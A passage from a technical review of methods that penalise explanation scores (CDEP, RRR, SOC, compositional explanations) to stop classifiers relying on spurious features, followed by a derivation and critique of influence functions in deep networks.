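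CDEP has the best result in every column, but the gain is small: it raises AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 on test images without patches. Leaving the patched images out of training achieves half of that improvement. This discards roughly 9,700 images, or 45% of the dataset, but requires knowing only which images contain a patch, not where the patch is. CDEP beats this method by 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. The standard deviations were below 0.006 and 0.012 respectively, so the difference is probably real for this dataset, though there were only three runs.

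The table suggests that the network trained with CDEP classifies patched images no better than the one trained without a penalty, although its AUC on all images is higher. Both versions of the test set contain all the malignant images, so the AUC on all images is a weighted average of the AUC for benign images without patches and the AUC for benign images with them. If half of the benign test images have patches, the AUC for the patched half is about 0.99 both with CDEP and without a penalty, and about 0.98 for the network that never saw a patch in training.

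Rounding makes each of these figures uncertain by about 0.015, so they are practically the same. A network trained without patches cannot have learned that patches mean "benign", yet it ranked the patched images almost perfectly. Either those images are easy to recognise as benign for some other reason, or patches happen to lower the cancer score of any such network. In both cases, performance on patched benign images is weak evidence about whether a network relies on the patch. Malignant lesions with patches beside them would provide a more informative test, but the dataset has none.

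Heatmaps provide some more direct evidence. Rieger and colleagues used GradCAM, which highlights the image regions that most influence a convolutional network's output for a class. In the examples they show, the unpenalised network gives weight to the patches and the CDEP network largely ignores them, while the maps for other images hardly differ. GradCAM is a useful check because the penalty uses a different explanation method, and a network could learn to score low on that method alone. But the heatmaps cover only selected images and don't measure the effect across the test set. The penalty also did not cover a weaker spurious feature, the rulers that appear more often beside malignant lesions, because nobody had marked them.

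### The RRR result on skin lesions

The largest difference in the table is RRR's poor performance. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients does not help with complex features and even prevents the network from learning relevant ones. Their experiment does not support such a broad conclusion, because RRR had to run under different conditions.

RRR needed so much memory that each batch could hold only 16 images. At that batch size, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had to be lowered to 0.00001 because higher values made the loss overflow. The standard rate for the skin-lesion network was 0.01, a thousand times larger. The paper acknowledges that the memory limit also ruled out a wider search over training settings. It has no result for an unpenalised network trained with the same small batches and low learning rate, so the drop from 0.87 to 0.75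 could come from the gradient penalty, too little training or both.

Another reason to doubt that 0.75 is the best RRR could do is that RRR with λ = 0 is ordinary training, which reached 0.87. A search that included very small values of λ, under the normal training settings, should have found a network at least close to that figure. The result shows that RRR was impractical for this network on the hardware available, which is a real disadvantage, but it does not show that an input gradient is a worse signal than a CD score for marking a patch as irrelevant. The results on DecoyMNIST, where both methods could be tuned, do not suggest that it is worse either.

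### Colour and shape on ColorMNIST

CD's ability to score groups matters more when the spurious feature occupies the same pixels as the relevant one. Rieger and colleagues built such a case, ColorMNIST, by giving each class of training digits its own colour and inverting the colours in the test set. A network that classifies by shape will do equally well on both sets, but one that classifies by colour will be systematically wrong on the test set, because each colour now corresponds to a different digit. The unpenalised network got 0.2% test accuracy, while guessing would give 10%.

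No mask can separate colour from shape here, since hiding the coloured pixels would also hide the digit. But a classifier can detect that a digit is red from one pixel, while it needs several to detect that the digit is a 7. Rieger and colleagues therefore set a target of zero for the CD score of single pixels. If no pixel can contribute alone, the classifier has to base its decision on combinations of pixels, which can carry shape.

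Penalising every pixel of every image would take too long, so for each batch they sampled positions, favouring those where digits often have ink. This also avoids wasting computation on black background pixels, whose CD scores are zero if black is encoded as zero.

The penalty raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, averaged over thirty runs. RRR stayed at 0.2%. Expected gradients reached 10.0%, but only when the penalty was so strong that the network predicted the same class for every image. On the advice of expected gradients' developers, Rieger and colleagues also penalised differences between the red, green and blue scores, but this did no better.

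RRR probably failed because its penalty does not distinguish between the two rules. A network that recognises shapes must also respond to changes in individual pixels, so its input gradients are not zero either. Shrinking all of them discourages the use of both shape and colour, so the penalty does not push the network away from the easier rule. A CD score for a single pixel is closer to measuring the effect of that pixel alone, which can be zero in a network that detects shapes.

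Suppose a hidden unit detects colour by adding up the red values of ten pixels, each equal to 1, with a bias of −4. Its output is 6. When CD scores one pixel, it assigns a tenth of the bias to that pixel, so the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the penalty applies. The proportional rule for the bias hid an interaction in an earlier example, but it helps here. If the pixel received the entire bias, the ReLU would turn 1 − 4 = −3 into zero, and the penalty would miss the colour detector.

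However, combinations of pixels can carry colour as well as shape. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the red values of two neighbouring pixels, and suppose part of the network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r_1 + r_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(r_1 - r_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(r_2 - r_1)$$

This is twice the smaller of the two values. If both pixels are fully red, each with a value of 1, the output is 2. To score the first pixel, CD gives the three units β values of 1, 1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 1, 1 and 0, and the final score is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. The second pixel also scores zero, so CD treats the whole output as an interaction and the penalty is zero. But the network has only detected that two adjacent pixels are red, which is true somewhere in every red digit.

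The penalty thus blocks the most direct way of reading colour but leaves indirect ways open. This might explain why accuracy stopped at 31%, although Rieger and colleagues did not examine which rules their networks had learned. The same limitation casts doubt on their suggestion that a single-pixel penalty also guards against texture, because a texture is a pattern across neighbouring pixels and therefore an interaction.

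On the inverted test set, colour and shape indicate different digits, so the CDEP network's 31% accuracy is roughly how often it classified by shape. The penalty had a large effect by that measure, since without the penalty the network almost never used shape. But a network that ignored colour should do about as well as on ordinary digits, and the same architecture reached 99% on DecoyMNIST once a penalty had removed the patch rule. The CDEP network still misclassified more than two thirds of the images, and Rieger and colleagues claim only a partial shift from colour to shape.

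The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. The instructions for *deep explanation penalization* give an improvement from 0.5% to 25.1%, without explaining why this differs from the paper. *Re-CDEP* includes instructions for the skin lesions, the film reviews and DecoyMNIST but not for ColorMNIST. Both versions of the result support the conclusion that the penalty helps substantially but leaves most of the problem in place.

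Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the images to greyscale would solve ColorMNIST. They built the dataset to measure reliance on colour, and it works for that because they know exactly how colour and label are related. Singh and colleagues call a test on simulated data a weaker form of reality check, even when the simulation captures reality well. For real images, a developer would first need to know of a difference between spurious and relevant features as clear as the one between one pixel and several. Few spurious features differ that clearly from relevant ones. The background behind a bird, for example, is a combination of pixels, just as the bird is.

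### Raising the importance of race in COMPAS

In the last of these experiments, Rieger and colleagues used CDEP to make a classifier rely more on a feature. The COMPAS dataset records information about criminal defendants in the United States and whether they committed another crime within two years. Courts have used predictions of reoffending to help decide whether to jail someone.

The inputs were the defendant's age group, sex, race and number of previous felonies, together with the severity and type of the alleged crime. Rieger and colleagues considered only black and white defendants, who make up 86% of the data. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of five units each, and measured what they call the wrongful conviction rate. This is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the model would have recommended for jail, also known as the false-positive rate. The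 results are averages over five runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Wrongful conviction rate, black | Wrongful conviction rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Race hidden from the network | 68.5% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| CDEP, importance of race raised | 68.8% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

With ordinary training, the network was more than twice as likely to wrongly recommend jail for a black defendant who would not reoffend as for a white one. Withholding race from the network barely helped. Rieger and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups in other features, such as age. A network without access to race still applies its rules about age and criminal record to both groups, and if those rules fit one group worse, it will make more errors on that group.

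Raising the importance of race could help if, for example, a previous felony is a weaker sign of future crime among black defendants than among white ones. Without race as an input, a network has to use the same weight for previous felonies in both groups, which would overstate the risk for black defendants. If it can combine race with the felony count, it can learn a separate weight for each group. The target therefore covers race together with its interactions, which a method that scores features one at a time could not express as directly.

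With CDEP, the wrongful conviction rate fell for both groups, but it fell more for black defendants, narrowing the gap from 0.25 to 0.19. The simpler method of hiding race narrowed the gap to 0.21, so most of CDEP's apparent advantage over it lies in lower rates for both groups. Black defendants were 1.95 times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly recommended for jail under CDEP, compared with 1.91 times when race was hidden.

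The small test set adds to the uncertainty. It was a tenth of the data, or at most about 620 people, so a change of two or three percentage points within one group may reflect only a few individuals. The standard deviation of the rate for black defendants under CDEP was 0.04, twice the difference between the gaps of 0.19 and 0.21.

The table also omits the opposite error, predicting that someone will not reoffend when they do. Any model can reduce wrongful recommendations by recommending jail less often, but it will then miss more people who reoffend. Compared with hiding race, CDEP lowered the wrongful conviction rate by 5 points for black defendants and 3 points for white defendants. If half of each group did not reoffend, these reductions alone would have raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, so the number of missed reoffenders probably increased. Rieger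 and colleagues compare their aim to equalised odds, a fairness standard that requires each kind of error to be equally common across groups, but they report only one kind. They also say that a full treatment of fairness was beyond their scope.

Setting a target for a feature's importance is an indirect way to pursue fairness. A high score for race shows that race affects the output, but not in which direction. A network that added a fixed amount to every black defendant's risk would also give race a high score, and it would make the disparity worse. The classification loss presumably led the network to use race more accurately, since accuracy did not fall, but the penalty did not guarantee this. A developer would have to measure the error rates after training, and could put them directly into the loss if they were the real concern.

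Even if the result were favourable, the network would treat two defendants with identical records differently because of their race, which many people would consider unfair regardless of the error rates. Hiding race from the network avoids this, but most of the difference in outcomes between racial groups remains.

COMPAS also differs from the other experiments as a test of spurious features, because race was not a feature that predicted the label in training and then failed in use. The training and test data came from the same source. The experiment shows that a CD target can make a network use a feature more and that its errors may then change in a useful way. The more common aim is to make a network use a feature less, and the evidence for this in images is a small gain on skin lesions, a partial success with colour and a result on DecoyMNIST that older methods matched. Later experiments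 found weaker results for CDEP, while Rieger and colleagues' tests on film reviews gave clearer gains.

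## Penalising word and phrase scores in text classifiers

Masks are easier to write for text than for images, because a developer can list the words a classifier should not use and a program can find them in every sentence. It is harder to decide what a word's score should measure, because a word's effect depends heavily on the words around it.

### Planted words in film reviews

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 128 hidden units to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and planted a spurious signal in the training data in three different ways:

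- **Inserted words.** Every positive review got the word "text" at a random position, and every negative review got "video". Neither word occurred in the original data.
- **Articles.** In the 27% of reviews where they changed an article, "a" appeared only in positive reviews and "the" only in negative ones.
- **Pronouns.** They did the same with "she" (positive) and "he" (negative), which affected about 2% of reviews.

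CDEP then pushed the CD scores of the planted words towards zero. The test reviews did not contain the planted signals.

| Planted signal | Test accuracy, no penalty | Test accuracy, CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| Articles | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| Pronouns | 64.2% | 78.0% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the unpenalised network had learned little beyond the inserted words. Jin and colleagues report 82% for a similar LSTM trained on unaltered reviews. Against that rough baseline, CDEP recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to the inserted words and a little over 40% of that lost to the articles.

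The pronoun result covers only test reviews that contain a pronoun, since accuracy on the others did not change. If pronouns are as rare in the test set of roughly 2,000 reviews, the result depends on about 40 reviews, and a gain of 14 points would mean five or six more classified correctly.

Rieger and colleagues did not compare CDEP with another penalty on this task, or with deleting the planted words. Deletion would have removed all three signals and lost almost no information about sentiment, because a review's sentiment rarely depends on an article or a pronoun. A penalty is more useful when the classifier needs the meaning of the listed words.

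### Scoring a word across many contexts

A list of words expresses a general rule, for example that "Muslim" is not in itself a sign of hate speech. A word's score in a single sentence is a poor way to enforce such a rule, because it also depends on the surrounding words. Deleting "interesting" from a review that calls a film "not interesting" makes the review less negative, so deletion gives "interesting" a negative score. That score reflects the combination with "not" and is little guide to how the classifier treats "interesting" in general.

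CD scores also depend on context, so Jin and colleagues defined a word's importance as its average effect over many possible contexts. Their simplest method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), scores a word or phrase as follows:

1. Train a language model on the classifier's training texts, so that it can propose plausible words for a gap in a sentence.
2. Remove the *N* words around the phrase and let the language model fill the gap, given the phrase and the rest of the sentence. Repeat this to get *K* versions of the sentence.
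3. Run the classifier on each version twice, once with the phrase in place and once with padding tokens, which are blank fillers, in its place.
4. Subtract the second output from the first and average the differences over the *K* versions.

In symbols, with $s$ for the classifier's output, $p$ for the phrase and $\hat{x}_k$ for the sentence with its $k$-th sampled context,

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\,s(\hat{x}_k) - s(\hat{x}_k \setminus p)\,\big]$$

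At each activation function, the sampled version of contextual decomposition averages the difference between the activation with β and the activation without it.

Sampling contexts can reduce the penalty on a classifier that uses a group's name appropriately. Suppose a classifier's hate score is 4 when a sentence contains both the name of a group and a dehumanising word, and 0 otherwise, which is roughly what a developer would want. Deleting the name from a hateful post lowers the score from 4 to 0, so plain deletion scores the name at 4. Squaring that score gives a penalty of 16, even though the classification was correct. If only one of five sampled contexts contains a dehumanising word, the SOC score is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.64. A biased classifier that added 2 for the name in every context would get an SOC score of 2 and a penalty of 4, whatever the samples were.

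The protection is incomplete. SOC replaces only the words near the phrase, so a dehumanising word further away stays in every sample, and the score for the name stays at 4. A language model trained on hateful posts may also keep generating hateful words around the phrase.

Jin and colleagues tested the scores on a BERT classifier for film reviews by comparing them with a linear word model, as Murdoch and colleagues had done for CD. The correlation for single words was 0.63 for SOC, 0.55 for the sampled version of CD, 0.31 for CD with Singh and colleagues' rules and 0.22 for plain deletion. On an LSTM, SOC's lead over deletion was much smaller (0.72 against 0.65), but CD with Singh and colleagues' rules reached only 0.25. However, this test favours SOC because SOC is designed to average over contexts, which the linear model ignores.

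Another of their experiments is more useful for judging a training signal. They trained an LSTM on normal reviews and also on single words with reversed labels. It classified full reviews as accurately as before. But when they scored words by feeding each one to the network by itself, the correlation fell to −0.38, while the correlations for SOC and the sampled CD stayed above 0.60. A network can evidently respond to a word differently in isolation than in a sentence. A penalty on the response to isolated words could therefore fall without changing how the classifier processes sentences.

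### Group identifiers in hate-speech classifiers

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) put SOC scores into the training loss of a BERT classifier in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. Hateful posts are rare and often name a group, so a classifier can learn to treat words like "Muslim", "gay" and "black" as evidence of hate. It then flags harmless text about those groups.

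The training data came from two sites with a high rate of hate speech. The larger set had 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, of which 2,027 were hateful. The other had 7,896 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, of which 1,059 were hateful. To find the words to penalise, Kennedy and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gab posts and picked 25 group identifiers from its most heavily weighted words. They used ten of these for Stormfront. The loss was

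$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{w \,\in\, x \cap G} \phi(w)^2$$

where $G$ is the set of identifiers and $\phi(w)$ is the SOC score, computed on the hate logit minus the non-hate logit. The score is a difference between ordinary outputs, so training needs no second derivatives. Five samples and a window of five words were enough for the penalty, and an epoch took about four times as long as without it.

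Kennedy and colleagues compared this with a penalty on plain deletion scores and with removing the identifiers from all training and test texts. To measure false alarms, they ran each classifier on *New York Times* articles that contained the identifiers, 12,500 for the Gab classifiers and 5,000 for the Stormfront ones. They assumed that none of the articles was hateful, so "news accuracy" in the table is the percentage of articles the classifier did not flag. The results are averages over ten runs:

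| Training | F1, Gab | News accuracy, Gab | F1, Stormfront | News accuracy, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Identifiers removed | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Deletion penalty, λ = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| SOC penalty, λ = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| SOC penalty, λ = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

With λ = 1, the SOC penalty cut the Gab classifier's false alarm rate on news from 22% to 10%. Training a classifier without the identifiers did just as well on news but hurt hate speech detection more. That classifier found 60% of the hateful Gab posts, compared with 69% under the SOC penalty. This is the best evidence so far for penalising a word instead of deleting it, since a post may be hateful only because of the group it names.

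No setting was best on every measure. The weaker penalty had the highest F1 on Gab, but its lead over the unpenalised classifier was within the variation between runs, and it removed only about a quarter of the false alarms. The deletion penalty lowered F1 on Gab by nearly four points, which fits the concern that it discourages the classifier from using an identifier together with its context.

The penalty also changed which words scored highest on the Gab test set. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking, and "infection" rose 2,556. Kennedy and colleagues take such rises as a sign that the classifier had learned from the context of the identifiers. The fall of "Muslim" is unsurprising, because the ranking uses the same kind of score that the penalty lowers. The rises are more informative, but some were for words with no obvious link to hate speech, such as "stayed", which rose 5,606 places.

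The SOC penalty had mixed effects when classifiers were tested on a different hate-speech dataset. Classifiers trained on Stormfront did better on Gab with the penalty (F1 rose from 53.8 to 56.8 at λ = 1), but those trained on Gab did worse on Stormfront (F1 fell from 42.8 to 39.2). Group names may predict hate on both sites, in which case a classifier that gives them less weight loses useful information. They are spurious when the classifier is applied to ordinary news.

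Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with the original code and confirmed only some of the results. On Gab, the SOC penalty at λ = 0.1 raised F1 from 60.1 to 64.2 and news accuracy from 70.5 to 74.6, although every figure was lower than in the original paper. On Stormfront, at λ = 1, news accuracy fell from 91.9 to 90.9. On a new set of tweets they added, F1 rose from 51.6 to 66.4 with the SOC penalty and to 69.1 with the deletion penalty, so sampling the context brought no advantage there.

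A penalty on a list of words also does not penalise patterns outside the list. *UNMASK* (2026) presents an automated search for spurious features and applies it to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The search found ten patterns, and classifiers based on BERT and on RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, relied on all ten in every run. Six contained identity terms. The other four included frequent use of "you" and insults such as "idiot", which had the largest effect on both classifiers. A list of group identifiers would miss these four. A person would still have to review the patterns found before penalising them, because an insult is often a good reason to call a comment toxic.

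### Targets from written explanations

In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced the word list with advice that people write about individual sentences. They wanted to adapt a trained classifier to a new kind of text without labelling much of it.

Annotators saw a sentence with each word coloured by its score. They labelled the sentence and, if the scores looked wrong, described the pattern and said which scores should rise or fall. In one example, a classifier had called the sentence "They prove more distressing than attractive" positive. The annotator described the pattern as a negative word followed by "than" and a positive word, and asked for a higher score for "distressing". A program turned this into a logical rule and searched the unlabelled texts for matches, allowing near-synonyms. It found "Self-flagellation is more depressing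 than entertaining" and gave it the same label and a higher target score for "depressing".

The penalty adds up the squared differences between scores and targets, where the target is 0 for a score that should fall and 1 for a score that should rise. The scores can belong to single words or phrases, or to interactions between two of them. The interaction between $p$ and $q$ is

$$\phi(p, q) = \phi(p) - \phi_{-q}(p)$$

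where $\phi_{-q}(p)$ is the score of $p$ after masking $q$. In the invented hate-speech classifier, with deletion scores, the group's name scores 4 when the dehumanising word is present and 0 when it is masked, so their interaction is 4. An annotator can ask for that interaction to stay high, which a list of words to ignore cannot express.

Yao and colleagues adapted classifiers from HatEval, another hate-speech dataset, to Gab, from Stormfront to Gab, and from reviews of music on Amazon to film reviews. Writing explanations took between 15 and 94 minutes per pair and produced 29 to 40 of them. For comparison, they spent the same time labelling randomly chosen texts and trained on those. The table gives F1 on the new texts for BERT-Large:

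| Training | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Music to film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 31.4 | 41.9 | 87.7 |
| Best result with random labels, same annotation time | 43.3 | 48.8 | 89.4 |
| Score targets only | 37.5 | 45.7 | 89.4 |
| Score targets and labels from the rules | 46.1 | 52.2 | 90.3 |
| All training labels | 52.5 | 53.8 | 94.4 |

Most of the improvement on hate speech came from the labels rather than the penalty. With BERT-Base, a smaller model, training on the rules' labels without the penalty gave 45.1, 49.0 and 86.0 on the three pairs. Adding the penalty raised these to 46.6, 51.1 and 87.3. The rules also supplied more training data than the random labels. For HatEval to Gab, the random-label comparison used 394 labelled posts, while the full method used 329 matched posts and another 1,400 that it assumed were harmless.

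The targets had a clearer effect on bias. Yao and colleagues computed the false-positive rate for artificial sentences containing each identity term and added up how far these rates were from the overall rate. A lower total means the classifier treats the groups more evenly. With targets alone, the total fell in every hate-speech comparison, for example from 124.3 to 55.5 for BERT-Large transferred from HatEval to Gab. Adding the rules' labels lowered it further in that case, to 15.3, but raised RoBERTa's total to 97.8, above the original classifier's 61.6. A higher F1 on Gab therefore did not guarantee more even treatment.

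Yao and colleagues also tested word and interaction targets separately, with BERT-Base and no labels from the rules:

| Targets | F1, HatEval to Gab | Bias, HatEval to Gab | F1, Stormfront to Gab | Bias, Stormfront to Gab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 29.5 | 115.6 | 42.1 | 16.0 |
| Words and phrases | 36.8 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 7.2 |
| Interactions | 31.8 | 170.7 | 43.2 | 8.5 |
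| Both | 39.9 | 56.2 | 45.7 | 12.6 |

Combining interaction targets with word and phrase targets gave the highest F1, but the gain over word and phrase targets alone was 3.1 points on one pair and 1.1 on the other. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviations, and there were only three runs. Bias was lowest without the interaction targets. The case for targeting interactions in text is therefore weak, even though interaction targets let people give more precise advice.

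One possible reason is that interaction scores are unreliable. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) tested several methods for scoring interactions, first on small artificial languages, where explanations are easier to check for faithfulness, and then on a natural-language task. Performance varied widely between methods, and good results on the artificial languages did not reliably carry over to natural language. A developer who wants to penalise an interaction score would need to validate it on the kind of text the classifier will process.

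## What an influence function says about a training example and its features

An influence function estimates how a model's parameters would differ if the training data had been slightly different, whereas input gradients, CD scores and SOC scores all describe a model that is already trained. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to find the data points that a fitted model depends on most, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

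Koh and Liang estimate the effect of changing an example's weight in the training loss, which includes removing the example, and the effect of changing its features. The second estimate has a separate value for each feature, so a developer can compare it with a mask.

### Changing an example's weight

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ with parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ training examples. At this minimum the gradient of $R$ is zero. If one example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves to a new point $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where

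$$\nabla_\theta R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

For a small $\epsilon$ the two minima are close together, so the first term is approximately $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the parameters. Solving for the shift and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the first estimate:

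$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Removing the example means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, so the predicted change in the parameters is $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, so it curves upward in every direction and has at most one minimum. It also assumes that the Hessian is positive definite and therefore invertible.

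### Changing an example's features

Suppose the input of a training example changes from $x$ to $x+\delta$ and its label stays the same. This is equivalent to removing the original example and adding the altered one, so the predicted change in the parameters is

$$-\frac1n H^{-1}\big[\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta,\hat\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]$$

where $z_\delta$ is the altered example. If $\delta$ is small, the difference in brackets is approximately $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\,\delta$. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example then gives the effect of each training feature on that loss:

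$$-\frac1n\;\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\;\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

For a model with $p$ parameters and $d$ input features, the factors are:

- **The test-loss gradient**, $\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$, has $p$ entries. Each entry is the rate at which the test loss changes with one parameter.
- **The inverse Hessian**, $H^{-1}$, is a $p \times p$ matrix. It converts a change in the training gradient into a shift of the minimum. The shift is large in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, because the other examples offer little resistance there.
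- **The mixed derivative**, $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, is a $p \times d$ matrix. It gives the rate at which the training example's gradient for each parameter changes with each of the example's features.

The product has $d$ entries, one for each feature of the training example. RBR penalises a simplified form of this quantity.

Koh and Liang computed influence with and without the inverse Hessian for a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, omitting the inverse Hessian made every training 7 look helpful and every training 1 look harmful. The full estimate showed that many of the training 7s were harmful.

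### A least-squares example

Consider a line through the origin, $y=\theta x$, fitted to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. The best slope is the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, or 8/6 = 1.333. If the third point had been at x = 1.01, the formula would predict the new slope as follows:

- The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2.
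- The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is $x(\theta x-y)$, and the derivative of that with respect to x is $2\theta x-y$. For the third point this is 2.667 − 3 = −0.333.
- The slope changes by −(1/3) × (1/2) × (−0.333) = 0.0556 per unit of x, so a shift of 0.01 raises it by 0.00056.

Refitting the line gives a slope of 8.03/6.0201, an increase of 0.00053. Most of the discrepancy comes from the assumption that δ is small. Using the exact difference between the two gradients gives a prediction of 0.000533, compared with a true change of 0.000532.

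Multiplying the parameter change by the test-loss gradient gives the predicted change in loss at a test point. At (3, 3) the line predicts 4, so the gradient is 3 × (4 − 3) = 3. The predicted rise in test loss is therefore 3 × 0.00056 = 0.0017, and the actual rise after refitting is 0.0016.

The table gives the change in slope for each of the three training points:

| Point | Removed, formula | Removed, refitted | x raised by 0.01, formula | x raised by 0.01, refitted |
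|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.056 | +0.067 | −0.00278 | −0.00279 |
| (2, 2) | +0.222 | +0.667 | −0.00556 | −0.00554 |
| (1, 3) | −0.278 | −0.333 | +0.00056 | +0.00053 |

The input gradient holds the line fixed, so it equals the line's slope, 1.333, at all three points. The influence function measures how much the line would move if a training x had been different. This influence differs between the points by up to a factor of ten, and it has the opposite sign for the third point.

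The third point also shows that an example can have a large influence on the fit while its feature has little. Removing the point lowers the slope by a quarter, but shifting its x hardly changes the slope because two effects nearly cancel. A larger x with the same y favours a flatter line. But it also moves the point farther from the origin, which gives it more effect on the fit, and because the point lies above the line, this pulls the slope up.

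The formula is least accurate for removing (2, 2), predicting a third of the true change, because it uses the curvature of the full dataset and this point supplies two thirds of that curvature. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) discuss an approximation that recomputes the Hessian without the removed examples. It takes more computation but is exact for a squared loss like this one.

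### Groups of examples and a spurious feature

In a large dataset, one example rarely supplies much of the curvature, but a spurious feature such as a hospital tag usually appears in many examples. Koh and colleagues tested the formula on groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, using logistic regression on five datasets. The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups similarly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the formula usually underestimated the size of the effect. They also note that removing one example from a cluster may barely change the model even when removing the whole cluster would change it a lot. Similarly, a tag on thousands of X-rays could have little influence in each one, because the classifier would still learn to use it from the others.

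In Koh and Liang's clearest demonstration, the misleading feature appeared in only a few examples. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children in the data, 3 had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 children had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

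Inspecting the model's weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. For a misclassified child, the four children in the training set had an estimated influence 30 to 40 times that of the next most influential patients. The feature-level estimate showed that much of this influence came from the "child" feature.

Koh and Liang also used the feature-level estimate to alter training images. Their classifier distinguished dogs from fish and originally got 591 of 600 test images right. For 57% of those 591, an invisible change to a single training image made the retrained classifier get the test image wrong. This is good evidence that the estimate can find changes that matter after retraining. But only the classifier's last layer was trainable, so it was equivalent to a logistic regression on fixed features and its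 loss was convex.

### Where the derivation fails in deep networks

A deep network's training loss is not convex, so it can have many minima. Training reaches different ones depending on the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The formula describes how one minimum moves, so it cannot predict that retraining will end up at a different one.

Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum. The gradient of the average loss is then not zero, so further training would change the parameters even if the data stayed the same. The loss may also have zero or negative curvature in some directions. If the curvature is zero in any direction, the Hessian has no inverse, and if it is negative, the point is not a minimum.

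The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. This shrinks the predicted shift most in flat directions, where the undamped formula predicts the largest shifts. With damping of 0.01, a curvature of 2 becomes 2.01, which hardly affects the estimate, but a curvature of 0.0001 becomes 0.0101, which makes the predicted shift about a hundred times smaller.

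The Hessian is also too large to invert directly, since a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided computing the Hessian by using an iterative method that only needs its product with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Others replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix, such as the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs and never has negative curvature for the usual losses.

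ReLUs cause another difficulty because their slope changes abruptly at zero and their second derivative is zero everywhere else. Koh and Liang found a similar problem in a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp corner. The formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples because the second derivative doesn't reflect how close an example is to the corner. When they smoothed the corner slightly for the influence calculation, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.95 with those measured by retraining.

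### Accuracy in deep networks

Koh and Liang's only test on a convolutional network trained end to end was encouraging. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86. The network had 2,616 parameters and had not converged, and they used damping of 0.01.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this success did not extend reliably to other networks. They trained a network on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, that was tiny enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the network from 8 to 50 units. Because the Hessian was exact, these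 errors cannot come from approximating its inverse, so a better solver would not remove them.

On the MNIST digits, the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a small convolutional network and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ResNet-50's correlation was 0.36 for the highest-loss image and 0.09 for an image with a typical loss. Weight decay did not always help, since VGG13, another image network, had a higher correlation on CIFAR-10 without it (0.73) than with it (0.63).

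For ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was a poor standard for comparison there. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all the images for two more passes, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, a change that can hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

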